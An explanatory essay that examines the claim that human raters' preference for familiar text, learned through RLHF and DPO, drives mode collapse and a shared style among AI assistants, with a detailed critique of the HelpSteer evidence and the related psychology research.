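# Typicality bias in human preference data and the claim that it gives AI assistants one common style

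## How preference training works, and the argument in five premises

Typicality bias is the tendency of people who rate AI answers to prefer the more familiar of two equally good answers. Developers train AI assistants on such ratings, so the raters' preference for the familiar may affect how a model writes. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) argues that it does, and that the bias is one pervasive reason why an assistant repeatedly asked for, say, a joke about coffee keeps returning the same joke.

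A wider argument builds on this. If raters everywhere tend to prefer familiar text, every developer who trains on ratings faces the same pressure, and different companies' assistants should drift toward one common style, whatever character each company intended. The way developers make an assistant shows why this conclusion requires more assumptions than the claim about repetition.

### From base model to assistant

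A language model starts as a base model, which its developer trains on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. The model generates a passage by repeatedly sampling from its predictions. Given the line "Tell me a joke about coffee", a base model could plausibly continue with a joke, a similar request about tea (since lines like this often appear in lists), or a forum user's complaint about the question. Its output is varied, but it makes a poor assistant because it may not do what the user asks.

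In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer collects prompts with good example answers and continues training the model on them until it reliably follows requests, such as telling a joke when asked for one.

Good example answers are expensive to write, and for complex tasks people often find it easier to judge an answer than to produce one. The next stage, preference optimization, therefore uses judgments. The developer takes two answers to the same prompt from the SFT model and asks a rater which is better. The resulting record contains the prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected answer. For the coffee prompt, the preferred answer might be the joke about the coffee that went to the police because it got mugged, and the rejected one the joke that cold brew is coffee on a gap year. The record doesn't include the rater's reason, so it looks the same whether the rater preferred the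 first joke because it was funnier or because it was familiar.

Developers collect these records in bulk. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that labelers for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant model, ranked between four and nine answers at a time. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs. Some developers also use AI feedback. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) describes Constitutional AI as a method in which a model critiques and revises its own outputs against written principles, and the critiques serve as the training signal. This reduces human labelling but makes the result depend on the principles.

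A statistical model named after Bradley and Terry turns the comparisons into scores. It assumes that each answer has a hidden score *r*, and that a rater's choice depends only on the gap between two scores:

*P*(A preferred to B) = exp(*r*A) / (exp(*r*A) + exp(*r*B))

With equal scores, the rater picks either answer half the time. If one answer leads by one point, the rater picks it about 73% of the time, and if it leads by two points, about 88%. Developers work backward from recorded choices to scores. They train a reward model, usually a copy of the language model altered to output a single number, to give the scores that make those choices most probable. The reward model can then score jokes that no rater saw. Any consistent preference among raters becomes a difference in scores, whatever its cause. If 55 raters in 100 pick the mugging joke over an equally funny one because it is more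 familiar, it gets a lead of about 0.2 points, the same lead it would get if they picked it that often because it was funnier.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model then generates answers, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the language model toward answers with high scores. Pushed without limit, this would end at whatever text happens to score highest, including odd text that exploits the reward model's errors. So developers subtract a penalty from the reward. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and the KL penalty is that distance between the trained model and its starting model, usually the SFT model, multiplied by a weight called beta. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, restate a known result about where such training should end:

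new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(score / beta)

Suppose the SFT model produces the mugging joke and the cold-brew joke equally often. If their scores are equal, training leaves those proportions unchanged. If the mugging joke scores one point higher, it becomes about 2.7 times as frequent as the cold-brew joke with beta at 1, and about 7.4 times as frequent with beta at 0.5, because a smaller beta increases the effect of a score gap.

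Rafailov and colleagues also credit the penalty with maintaining diversity and preventing collapse onto single high-reward answers. Experiments support that claim less than one would expect. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) reports that raising the weight of the penalty lowered performance, as expected, but also reduced the variety of answers to a given prompt. The formula describes an ideal end point that a real training run may not reach.

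Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, aims for the same result without a separate reward model. The formula above links scores to probabilities, so one can calculate the score that the trained model implicitly gives an answer from how much more probable the answer has become relative to the starting model. The calculation also includes a term that depends only on the prompt, which cancels when one compares two answers to that prompt. Substituting the implied scores into the Bradley-Terry model gives a training rule that works on the comparison records directly. For each record, it raises the probability of the preferred joke and lowers that of the rejected one, with a larger adjustment where the model's implied ranking is wrong. DPO is simpler to run than RLHF and has become a standard alternative for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.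 It does not protect against bias in the ratings, because it fits the same comparisons under the same assumptions.

### Repetition within a model and resemblance between models

Mode collapse occurs when a model concentrates on a few answers even though many others would be equally good. The term comes from generative adversarial networks, an older kind of generative model whose output could grow more repetitive as training continued. Zhang and colleagues illustrate it with five separate requests for a coffee joke that all return the same mugging joke. A model that always gives the same answer to a multiplication problem has not collapsed, because other answers would be wrong. In *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2025) use the related term "generative monoculture" for output that is narrower than the available training data, such as uniformly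 positive reviews of books with a mixed reception. They note that narrowing can also help, as when a model favours efficient code.

The assistant register is the wording, format, length and tone that chatbots tend to share. An online essay, *Generative AI mode collapse*, discusses it together with mode collapse and mentions "ChatGPTese" as a name for text that has begun to sound the same. But one can occur without the other. For example, a model might write a hundred different coffee jokes, all in the same chirpy tone and each followed by an offer to write another.

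Kirk and colleagues measured something close to this separation by drawing 16 outputs for each of 500 prompts and computing diversity both among the outputs for a single prompt and across outputs for different prompts. Compared with SFT, RLHF substantially reduced diversity within a single prompt on two of their three metrics. It reduced diversity across prompts much less, though they read that reduction as evidence that RLHF models lean toward one style even when the prompt changes. These results come from summaries of Reddit posts. They found no meaningful differences among models trained to follow general instructions, and suspected that their metrics suit only short outputs.

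All of that concerns a single model. Whether different developers' models resemble one another is a separate question. Suppose two assistants are each asked for a coffee joke a hundred times. If one always returns the mugging joke and the other always returns a pun on "depresso", neither shows any variety, yet they have no joke in common. If both instead rotate through the same fifty jokes in the same proportions, each is varied, but a user could not tell them apart. Low diversity within each model therefore does not establish that the models are similar to each other, and a remedy that makes each model more varied may leave them just as alike as before.

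### The argument

The argument that typicality bias gives AI assistants one common style has five premises:

1. Raters favour familiar text among equally good answers.
2. Rewards learned from their ratings carry that preference.
3. Optimization amplifies the preference into narrow output.
4. The pull has the same direction for every developer.
5. Stated design goals do not cancel it.

The first premise is a claim about how people judge answers of equal quality. If familiar answers are better on average, perhaps because they are clearer, then raters who choose them show good judgment and there is no bias to pass on. The second premise nearly follows from the Bradley-Terry model, which turns any consistent preference into a score gap, although a real reward model may learn the preference too weakly or too strongly. The third premise is about the size of the effect, since a slight preference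 for the mugging joke would do little harm if training left the other jokes nearly as frequent as before.

Premises 1 to 3 imply that each model will be repetitive, but assistants could still differ from one another. Premise 4 adds that the models repeat the same things. Premise 5 rules out the obvious way to avoid this, which is for a developer to choose a distinctive character and train for it.

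### Where the argument came from

Public discussion of mode collapse in language models goes back at least to *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a post by a researcher who writes as Janus and was then at the AI safety company Conjecture. Janus compared OpenAI's base model davinci with text-davinci-002, which was trained to follow instructions. The instruction-trained model answered the question "are bugs real?" with nearly the same template each time, and when asked for a random number up to 100 it strongly favoured 97. Janus first blamed RLHF, then added a correction saying that OpenAI had instead fine-tuned the model on highly rated samples. Because ratings had still selected the training text, a bias among raters could affect the model without any reinforcement learning.

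The correction started a dispute about the cause. A reply on the forum LessWrong, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, reported that the collapse was stronger in text-davinci-002 than in models trained with RLHF. A commenter on that post was unconvinced and pointed to ChatGPT's poetry, which kept rhyming even when users asked for unrhymed verse.

More systematic studies followed. Kirk and colleagues (ICLR 2024) compared the stages of training on a common base model. O'Mahony and colleagues (2024), in *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, also measured diversity at each stage, and found that the effects of supervised and reward-based training depend on whether diversity is measured in single-token predictions or whole outputs. A longer version of their abstract cites the well-known complaint that ChatGPT seems to have only a handful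 of jokes. Hamilton (2024), in *Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration*, collected 4,374 stories from three OpenAI models while varying the supposed author's gender, ethnicity and education. The newest model, gpt-3.5-turbo, repeatedly used characters named Amara, Rachel and Mary, whatever author the prompt requested. Hamilton suspected that too much alignment training was the cause, but the comparison included no base model, and successive commercial models may differ in many other ways.

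These studies looked for the cause mainly in the training procedure. In October 2025, Zhang and colleagues located it in the data instead, arguing that biased preference data could produce mode collapse even with a perfect reward model and a perfect optimizer. ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, lists their paper in its 2026 programme. The paper defends premises 1 to 3. It supports the first with a regression on human ratings of equally correct answers. It builds the second into its account of the reward, which adds a term for familiarity to true quality, and derives the third from the formula for the end point of training. The derivation uses the base model as the starting point for the KL penalty, whereas the usual pipeline uses the SFT model, so it does not cover narrowing that happens during SFT.

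Premises 4 and 5 go beyond what Zhang and colleagues showed. They tested models from several developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, but their diversity scores compare each model's answers only with its own other answers. In their derivation, preference training pulls each model toward the answers its own base model rates most probable. Two companies' models would therefore end up with the same coffee joke only if that joke were the most typical one for both base models. That is plausible, since developers train on much of the same public text. The regression also gives a hint of it, because the results were similar when base models from two different companies were used to measure familiarity. Only a direct comparison of models could settle the question.

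Design goals are another difficulty for the argument. In the derivation, familiarity decides between answers of equal true quality. But if a developer wants a dry, laconic assistant and instructs raters to prefer dry, laconic jokes, those jokes no longer tie with the others. Whether the assistant ends up with that character depends on how strong the instructed preference is compared with the raters' preference for the familiar. Even if it does, familiarity can still break ties among the dry jokes, so the assistant might tell the same joke repeatedly while being quite unlike its competitors.

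## What "typical" means, and why people might like it

Whether raters favour typical text depends on what "typical" means, and people in the debate use the word for at least four different properties. Zhang and colleagues rely mainly on two. The psychology research they cite is about text that a person finds familiar and easy to read, but they measure typicality by the probability a base model gives a text. They connect the two by assuming that a model trained to predict an enormous body of text will give high probability to the kind of text people often read. This is a reasonable rule of thumb, but a text can have one property without the other.

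### Four meanings of the word

Familiarity depends on the reader as well as the text. The joke about the coffee that got mugged is familiar only to raters who have heard it before.

Prototypicality is the degree to which a thing represents its category. *Effects of typicality and arousal* (Blijlevens et al., 2012), a study of product design, defines typicality this way. A joke can be prototypical without being familiar. A new pun about espresso in the usual question-and-answer form is a good example of a coffee joke, even though nobody has heard it before.

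Likelihood, the probability a base model gives to a text, depends on the model's training data and on the prompt. Zhang and colleagues average the logarithm of this probability over tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes. Without this kind of averaging, long texts would nearly always count as less typical than short ones, because each extra token multiplies the text's probability by a number below one. *Making the Most of your Model* (Yoshida, 2023) cites an extreme case from machine translation, in which Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) found that their model gave the highest probability to an empty output for 51.8% of their test sentences.

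In information theory, a text is typical if its surprise is close to the average for texts from the same source. The surprise of a text, in bits, is the base-2 logarithm of one divided by its probability. A text can therefore be atypical because it is too predictable or because it is too surprising.

The most likely outcome may not be typical in this sense, as a biased coin shows. Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time and is tossed 100 times. The most probable sequence is 100 heads, because heads is more likely on every toss. Its probability is about 3 in 10 quadrillion, and any particular sequence of 70 heads and 30 tails is about 110 billion times less probable. But there are roughly 3 × 10²⁵ such sequences and only one with all heads, so the number of heads falls between 60 and 80 about 98% of the time and in practice never reaches 100. The average surprise is 88 bits. A sequence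 with 70 heads has exactly that much, but the all-heads sequence has only 51, so it is not typical.

Yoshida gives one version of this example with a 60% coin and another with words. In the second, each position in a four-word sentence, such as "Joe eats delicious toast", has one common word with a probability of 10% and 90 rarer words with a probability of 1% each. The most probable sentence consists of the four common words, yet about 66% of sentences from this source contain none of them. Always writing the most probable sentence would therefore produce blander text than the source does.

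Likely text can also be better. In another of Yoshida's examples, each sentence of a long document has a small, independent chance of containing a typo. A typical document contains several typos, while the most probable one contains none. A rater who prefers the more likely of two answers may therefore prefer it because it has fewer mistakes.

The term "typicality bias" can mislead, because the bias, as Zhang and colleagues model it, pulls an assistant toward the most probable answers, which are often atypical in the information-theoretic sense. Yoshida describes locally typical sampling, a method that aims for the amount of information found in natural text. On the four-word sentences it would favour the rare words, the opposite of what typicality bias would do.

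The table applies the four meanings to three short texts about coffee. The entries are judgments, and checking those in the last two columns would require a base model's actual probabilities.

| Text | Familiar to the rater? | Prototypical? | Likely under a base model? | About as surprising as average? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The mugging joke | Only if the rater has heard it | Yes, as a coffee joke | Yes, after a request for a coffee joke | Probably not: too predictable |
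| "Brazil produces more coffee than any other country." | The style is, the exact words may not be | Yes, as an encyclopedia sentence | Fairly, in an article on coffee; not after a request for a joke | Probably, among encyclopedia sentences |
| "Nothing beats the smell of fresh coffee in the morning." | Yes, to most fluent readers | Yes, as small talk; no, as good description | Yes, in casual writing about coffee | Probably not: too predictable |

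A base model may give the mugging joke a high probability because it appears on many web pages, even if a particular rater has never heard it. If that rater prefers it to an equally funny alternative, the reason must be something other than recognition, such as a conventional form or easy wording, which likely text tends to have. The psychological mechanism behind the preference therefore affects whether likelihood is a good stand-in.

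### Repeated exposure

The best-known effect that Zhang and colleagues cite is mere exposure, which Robert Zajonc described in 1968. People come to like a thing more simply because they have encountered it repeatedly. Mrkva and Van Boven (2020), in *Salience Theory of Mere Exposure*, describe the usual experiment. Participants watch a slideshow in which, for example, two items appear nine times each, two appear three times and two appear once, and then rate how much they like each item. More than 100 experiments over 50 years have found that people prefer the items that appear more often.

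The size of the effect depends heavily on the experimental conditions. Bornstein (1989), in *Exposure and Affect*, analysed the studies from the two decades after Zajonc's paper and found that it varied with the kind and complexity of the stimulus, the length of each exposure, the order of presentation and the delay before rating. Mrkva and Van Boven report from the same analysis that the effect was moderate when a presentation mixed many stimuli and not significant when each stimulus was shown in its own presentation.

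Mrkva and Van Boven think this is because people respond to how often they have seen a thing relative to other things. They compared past experiments in which participants saw certain Chinese characters nine times and rated them from −3 to 3. The average rating was 0.77 when other characters in the slideshow appeared three times, 0.20 when others appeared 81 times, and −0.02 when others appeared 243 times. The experiments may have differed in other ways, but when Mrkva and Van Boven varied relative and absolute exposure separately in an experiment of their own, relative exposure raised liking and absolute exposure had no significant effect.

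This moderately supports the typicality hypothesis. A rater sees each answer once, so any repetition must have happened earlier, over years of mixed reading and conversation. That is more like the mixed slideshow than like being shown one item alone. Relative familiarity may also matter when a rater compares two answers, since the rater may have heard one joke dozens of times and the other never.

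The experiments still differ greatly from the rating task. Most of them used shapes, faces, single words or characters that participants couldn't read. They did not ask people to choose between two answers to a question. They also repeated the same item, so they show little about whether long experience with puns would make a rater like the mugging joke the first time they hear it.

Research on whole sentences is a little more relevant. *Middle ratings rise regardless of grammatical construction* (2021) reports that repeated exposure raised people's ratings of how acceptable sentences were by only about half a point on a seven-point scale. The ratings rose early, then levelled off well below the maximum. But acceptability ratings measure whether people think a sentence is well formed, and people can find a sentence acceptable without liking it.

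Exposure may also matter most for things people initially find unremarkable. In *The mere exposure effect depends on an odor's initial pleasantness*, Delplanque, Coppin and colleagues (2015) had participants smell various odours over several sessions. Neutral and mildly pleasant odours became more pleasant with repetition, but unpleasant and very pleasant ones did not. If raters respond to text in the same way, familiarity would help a middling joke when it is compared with another middling joke, but would do little for a terrible or very funny one.

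### Ease, recall and expectation

Processing fluency is the feeling that something is easy to take in. Zhang and colleagues cite work, including a 2004 paper by Reber, Schwarz and Winkielman, for the idea that people perceive easy material as truer and better. This explanation would also apply to the rater who has never heard the mugging joke, because a new text can be easy to read if its words and structure are common. Base-model likelihood also seems better suited to measuring how easy a text is to read than whether a particular person has seen it before.

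Fluency is also a proposed explanation for the mere exposure effect: repetition makes a thing easier to process, and people like the ease. If that is correct, the two effects are one line of evidence, and Zhang and colleagues should not count them as two. Zajonc's own explanation was that people are wary of new things and relax after repeated contact does them no harm. On that account, only things a person has already encountered gain an advantage. *Mere Exposure*, a short review article, rejects fluency as an explanation, noting that the effect occurs even when people are not aware of having seen the stimuli. But Mrkva and Van Boven point to later research in which the effect was smaller or absent without awareness, so the question remains open.

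In Experiment 2 of *When Challenging Art Gets Liked*, 24 participants at the University of Vienna rated portraits before and after repeated exposure, seeing each picture for half a second. They clearly preferred the portraits that were easier to process both times, but repetition did not make them like any of the portraits more. With so few participants, this is weak evidence that repetition has no effect. The preference for easier portraits is more useful here, since a rater reading an answer for the first time is in a similar position to the participants before the repeated exposure.

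Typicality bias might be stronger for conventional prose than for jokes that people recognize, even though the recognizable joke is the standard illustration. Mrkva and Van Boven describe a variant of the fluency theory in which ease increases liking only when people take the ease as a sign that they like the thing. Someone who knows why it feels easy may discount the feeling. A rater who thinks "I've heard this one" knows why the joke feels easy, while a rater reading a smooth but unremarkable paragraph has no such explanation.

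Zhang and colleagues also cite the availability heuristic, which Tversky and Kahneman described in 1973. People judge how common or probable something is by how easily examples come to mind, so someone who can readily recall plane crashes may overestimate how often planes crash. The heuristic could lead a rater to accept a familiar claim as correct without checking it. But because it concerns judgments of frequency, it doesn't directly explain why a rater would find a familiar joke funnier.

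Schema congruity theory concerns how well new information matches what a person already expects. Zhang and colleagues use it to predict that people accept matching information with less critical thought. Another well-known prediction of the theory points partly the other way. People should like a mild mismatch more than a perfect match if they can resolve the mismatch with a little effort. Jokes seem to fit this prediction, since a punchline usually fails when the listener sees it coming. Hekkert (2006), in *Design aesthetics*, similarly argues that people generally prefer what takes less effort, yet enjoy working to find a connection, which is why they do crosswords.

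### Evidence that people also like the unfamiliar

Liking does not always keep rising with exposure. *Headlines win elections* (2023), an experiment with fictitious news headlines, reports that earlier work found reliable effects at about 10 presentations and, for some kinds of stimuli, a reversal at 30 or more. Yoshida describes a similar pattern in ratings of machine-written text, which rise with likelihood up to a point and then fall. But *Repeated Listening Increases the Liking for Music Regardless of Its Complexity* found that liking rose for both simple and complex music, although the researchers had expected people to tire of the simple music and warm to the complex music.

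Whether repetition makes people like something more or less may depend on the task they are doing. *Aesthetic Processing Differences Between Representational and Defamiliarized Photographic Images* (2026) observes that studies in which liking rises usually have people look first and judge later, while studies in which people judge continuously tend to find fatigue. Paid raters judge continuously. They may see each answer only once, but after a few weeks they will have read the same opening phrases and closing offers of help many times, and they might start to mark them down. That would weaken typicality bias among experienced raters, or even reverse it for the most overused wording.

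Other research treats liking for the typical and liking for the new as operating together. Hekkert, Snelders and van Wieringen published three studies of this in 2003, which Wozniak (2012) summarizes. In one, participants rated pictures of sanders, telephones and teakettles for typicality, novelty and attractiveness. Neither typicality nor novelty alone correlated significantly with attractiveness, because the more typical products were rated as much less novel, so each hid the other's effect. Once the analysis allowed for this, both correlated with attractiveness at above 0.75.

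A further study addressed the worry that people call a design typical because they like it. Participants judged the similarity of every pair among 14 telephones, and the researchers used these judgments to measure how central each telephone was to the group, without asking anyone how typical it looked. This measure and novelty together explained 60% of the differences in attractiveness, about as much as the 56% explained by novelty and participants' own typicality ratings. The result is encouraging for anyone who, like Zhang and colleagues, wants to measure typicality without asking raters to judge it.

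Hekkert describes the preferred products as those with the best combination of typicality and novelty, following the industrial designer Raymond Loewy's slogan "most advanced, yet acceptable". Novel things tend to be less typical, so a study that measures only typicality will mix the two effects in its estimate, and it can find almost no effect when both are strong but cancel out. Similarly, a regression of ratings on likelihood alone measures the net effect of typicality and novelty. That is enough to predict what a reward model will learn from those ratings, but it doesn't show that raters dislike novelty.

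The balance between typicality and novelty could easily differ between a rating job and ordinary life. Wozniak's summary mentions a suggestion that people favour typical things when they have little time to look, and raters often work quickly. *The joint effect of typicality and novelty on aesthetic pleasure* proposes that the balance depends on how safe or at risk people feel, because typicality meets a need for safety and novelty meets a need to explore. A rater whose employer checks their choices against those of other raters has a reason to make safe choices. Both points make typicality bias more plausible in paid work than a general theory of taste would suggest, although neither study tested raters of text. Chen, Whitfield and colleagues (2025), in *Categorization and Aesthetic Preference*, note that research does not yet fully explain why typicality sometimes outweighs novelty and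 sometimes the reverse.

Song lyrics provide evidence from actual text. Berger and Packard (2018), in *Are Atypical Things More Popular?*, found that songs were more popular when their lyrics differed more from the rest of their genre. According to an account from the Association for Psychological Science, they took 1,879 songs from the Billboard download charts for seven genres, used software to measure how much each song dealt with various topics, and compared the results with the genre's average. The association held after they accounted for the artist, radio airplay and other factors. They also looked at 410 songs that appeared on two genre charts at once, which let them compare genres while keeping the song the same. These songs generally ranked higher in the genre where their lyrics stood out more.

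The effect was modest. According to the Marketing Science Institute, a 16% increase in difference was associated with an improvement of one chart position. Berger also told Knowledge at Wharton (2018) that in pop music, similarity did better than difference. The benefit came from unusual topics, and Berger and Packard found no such relationship for style, which they measured through small words such as prepositions and conjunctions. If the same were true of assistants, a preference for novelty would favor jokes about unexpected subjects but do little to vary how they are told.

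Other studies of music have found different results. *Unique in what sense?* (Yu, Cheung and colleagues, 2022) analysed more than 50,000 songs and found that those with more novel lyrics, chords or sound tended to be less popular. *Novelty and Cultural Evolution in Modern Popular Music* (O'Toole and Horvát, 2022) found that the songs that stayed longest on the charts were moderately novel in both sound and lyrics. The choice of songs may explain some of the disagreement. Berger and Packard compared only songs that had already charted, which left out songs too odd to attract an audience. Raters are in a somewhat similar position when both answers come from a model that already writes acceptable text, so it is unsafe to assume that they will prefer the more conventional answer.

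But a chart position reflects the choices of people who hear a song many times, alongside others like it, and can get bored of it. A rater who reads the mugging joke once, next to one alternative, can't know that the assistant will tell the same joke to everyone who asks. Every rater can sincerely prefer that joke in the comparison, even if they would all rather use an assistant that varied its jokes.

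## Whether raters prefer typical text when quality is equal

Ordinary preference data can't be used to test whether raters prefer typical text when quality is equal, because it doesn't record how good each answer was. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran their main test on a dataset in which raters had scored several aspects of each answer separately.

### The HelpSteer test

That dataset is HelpSteer (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023), from the chip company Nvidia. One of Nvidia's models wrote four answers to each of about 10,000 prompts. About 200 contractors in the United States then scored the answers from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They scored each answer on its own rather than choosing between two.

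Zhang and colleagues paired answers to the same prompt, kept 6,874 pairs in which both answers had the same correctness score, and counted the answer with the higher helpfulness score as the winner. In their model, correctness represents an answer's true quality and helpfulness represents the reward it would earn. If likelihood helps predict which of two equally correct answers wins, they attribute that to typicality bias.

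To measure typicality, they used two base models, Llama 3.1 405B Base and GLM 4.5 Base, to compute each answer's average log-likelihood per token. They then fitted a version of the Bradley-Terry model in which the gap in likelihood takes the place of the gap in scores:

*P*(A more helpful than B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−alpha × (*L*A − *L*B)))

Here *L* is the average log-likelihood per token. If alpha were zero, likelihood would not help predict the winner. The estimates of alpha were 0.57 with Llama and 0.65 with GLM, each with a standard error of 0.07, so chance alone would be very unlikely to produce them.

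If one answer is a standard deviation more likely than the other, its odds of winning rise by a factor of 1.42 (Llama) or 1.47 (GLM), which raises an even chance to about 59%, a gain of about 9 percentage points. The paper also reports a 17 to 19 percentage point increase in win probability in the same sentence as the odds, so a reader could easily take both figures to describe one standard deviation. The results table shows that this increase spans two, from one standard deviation below the rival answer (about 41%) to one above it (about 59%).

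Many pairs have a smaller gap than that. If the gaps follow a bell curve, the fitted model implies that the more typical answer wins about 57% of the time overall. The tendency is real but much weaker than some readers of the paper have concluded. The Decoder's news article *Verbalized Sampling is a simple prompt technique* reported that raters "almost always" picked the likelier answer.

The 57% probably also leaves out ties, where two answers have the same helpfulness score, because the test requires a winner and a loser. HelpSteer's 37,120 rated answers make up roughly 55,000 same-prompt pairs, but the largest analysis by Zhang and colleagues used 28,283. Some pairs are missing because they used only the training portion of the data, but most are presumably ties. Typicality made no visible difference to the ratings in those ties, so the effect across all equally correct answers would be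 smaller.

The regression estimates the effect of *average* log-likelihood per token, but the reward formula in the same paper multiplies alpha by the log-likelihood of the *whole* answer. For a 100-token answer, the whole-answer log-likelihood is 100 times the average, so one can't insert 0.57 directly into the formula.

The analysis of all 28,283 pairs included answers that differed in correctness and added that difference as a second predictor. Alpha fell slightly, to 0.46 with Llama and 0.49 with GLM, which Zhang and colleagues take as confirmation. But the odds per standard deviation rose to 1.80 and 1.83, because the standard deviation itself was larger. The published figures imply that it was about 0.6 in the matched pairs and about 1.3 in the full set. Answers that differ in correctness evidently tend to differ much more in likelihood too. One plausible reason is that wrong or garbled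 answers are often improbable, in which case likelihood is partly a measure of quality.

### Equal correctness is not equal quality

HelpSteer's guidelines define a correct answer as one that is factual and covers everything the prompt asks for. Such an answer can still be muddled or repetitive, and raters scored those faults separately, under coherence. Wang and colleagues report a correlation of 0.63 between coherence and helpfulness. Zhang and colleagues matched pairs only on correctness, so the two answers in a pair could differ in coherence. A base model usually assigns a higher probability to a clear answer than to a muddled one, so raters who reward clarity would produce a positive alpha even if they had no preference for typical text.

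In the HelpSteer paper, Wang and colleagues used a base model's perplexity to measure automatically how coherent their own trained models were. Perplexity is the average log-likelihood per token in another form (the higher the likelihood, the lower the perplexity). They chose Llama 2 13B partly because it did well on a standard test that uses shuffled text, with an accuracy of 98.5% on Reddit posts and 99.7% on legal documents. The same quantity is therefore used to measure typicality in one paper and coherence in the other, so the HelpSteer regression can't show which of the two the raters were responding to.

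The correctness scores are also noisy. In *HelpSteer2*, the paper on the successor dataset, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) note that only one person rated each answer in the original. When they began to collect several ratings per answer, agreement on correctness was 0.47, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Clearer guidelines and stricter checks raised it to 0.72, and discarding the most disputed answers raised it to 0.79. If single ratings in HelpSteer were about as unreliable as that first batch, many of the "equally correct" pairs contain one answer that is more correct than the other. If the more correct answer is also the more probable one, the regression will attribute the effect of its correctness to typicality. Adding correctness as a predictor, as in the larger analysis, doesn't solve this, because it uses the same noisy scores.

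HelpSteer is also an odd place to look for a bias that matters most in creative writing, because Wang and colleagues gave extra weight to five tasks, including summarization, rewriting and extraction, in which the prompt usually contains a text to work from. The average prompt was nearly 2,500 characters long. A base model assigns each answer a probability given that text, so answers that stay close to the source will tend to get a high probability. Users often want this faithfulness, but it can go too far. One of the examples used to train the raters was a "summary" that merely copied the opening sentence of a passage about blue light. A base model would probably assign that copy a fairly high probability, but the example's helpfulness score was 0.

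One strength of the test is that all the answers came from one model, so raters weren't choosing between the house styles of different companies. Two unrelated base models also gave similar results, and not every flaw pushes alpha upward, since any taste for novelty would lower it. Still, the estimate is best read as the effect of familiarity plus whatever aspects of quality the correctness scores miss, and the second part is probably not small. The dataset is public and already contains coherence scores, so anyone could remove part of the uncertainty by matching the pairs on coherence too and seeing how much of alpha is left.

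### Four more datasets

Zhang and colleagues ran a second, simpler test on other preference data. They drew 2,500 pairs of answers from each of four datasets and measured how often the preferred answer was also the one to which a base model assigned the higher probability. They used five smaller base models from Google's Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen families. If likelihood were unrelated to preference, the preferred answer would be the more likely one in half of the pairs.

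| Dataset | Who judged the answers | Preferred answer was likelier: range across base models | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR (summaries of Reddit posts) | People | 51.6% to 56.4% | 53.8% |
| HelpSteer2 | People | 56.2% to 60.8% | 58.6% |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 57.5% to 60.2% | 58.8% |
| Skywork Preference | A mixture | 58.8% to 61.7% | 59.9% |

Zhang and colleagues describe these rates as 4 to 12 points above chance, but two of the twenty, both for the TL;DR summaries, fall below that range. With 2,500 pairs, the margin of error is about 2 points either way, so the lowest rate, 51.6%, is compatible with no effect. They also report that larger base models give higher rates. Within the Gemma and Llama families, larger models do give rates one or two points higher on average, but the highest single rate came from Qwen3-4B, one of the two smallest models.

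"Verbalized Sampling" concludes that human annotators prefer typical text, but only two of its four datasets consist of human judgments. GPT-4 made the choices in UltraFeedback, and Skywork combines data from different sources. The effect is weakest in the TL;DR summaries, one of the two human datasets.

A more basic problem is that this test doesn't control for quality. If good answers are more probable on average, a rater with no bias would still prefer the more probable answer more than half the time. In HelpSteer2, the two answers to a prompt could differ considerably in quality because they always came from different sources, which included human writers and models with 8 billion to 340 billion parameters. A stronger model may well write answers that are both better and more probable.

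Zhang and colleagues explain that they couldn't repeat the regression because most of these datasets lack separate scores for correctness and helpfulness. HelpSteer2 has both, along with coherence scores, and at least three people rated each answer, so repeating the matched test there would clearly improve on the original. It might also find a smaller effect, because correctness accounts for about 89% of the variation in helpfulness in HelpSteer2, compared with about 73% in HelpSteer. That leaves less variation for familiarity or anything else to explain. Wang and colleagues suggest that correctness matters more in the newer data because nearly all of the answers are coherent. More reliable ratings may be another reason.

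### Older studies in which ratings rise and then fall

Researchers compared likelihood with human ratings several years before anyone proposed typicality bias as a cause of mode collapse. They wanted to know the best way to sample text from a model, and found that the most likely text was often bad.

In *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020) asked 146 crowdworkers to rate text that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, had produced at many levels of likelihood. Ratings rose with likelihood up to a point and then fell, a pattern the researchers called the likelihood trap. One prompt was the beginning of a news story about the Atlanta Falcons, an American football team. The least likely continuation was gibberish, a fairly likely one was a sensible sentence about the team's season, and the most likely one soon repeated the prompt.

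Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022), in *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation*, drew on information theory to propose that people expect text to carry close to the average amount of information for the language, and dislike text with much more or much less. To test this, they generated stories and news summaries with several sampling methods and had people rate them. The information in the best-rated stories clustered around the model's average, and the worst-rated stories tended to be too predictable. This held after they adjusted for length. In the terms of the previous section, raters preferred text that was typical in the information-theoretic sense and disliked the most probable text.

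This apparent conflict with a positive alpha probably arises because the raters saw different kinds of text. Meister and colleagues included methods that deliberately search for the most probable output, so their sample contained a lot of dull, predictable text. HelpSteer's answers came from random sampling, which seldom produces such text. In the GPT-2 experiment, the region past the peak held less than 0.5% of the model's probability, so nearly everything the model would write in ordinary use lay on the rising side of the curve. A study of ordinary samples should therefore find that people prefer more probable text, even if they would dislike the most probable text.

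This limits what one can infer from alpha. The HelpSteer regression fits a single slope, so it can't detect a peak. It supports the claim that raters lean toward the likelier of two ordinary answers, but it doesn't show that they would keep doing so as answers became increasingly predictable, which is the direction typicality bias is supposed to push a trained model.

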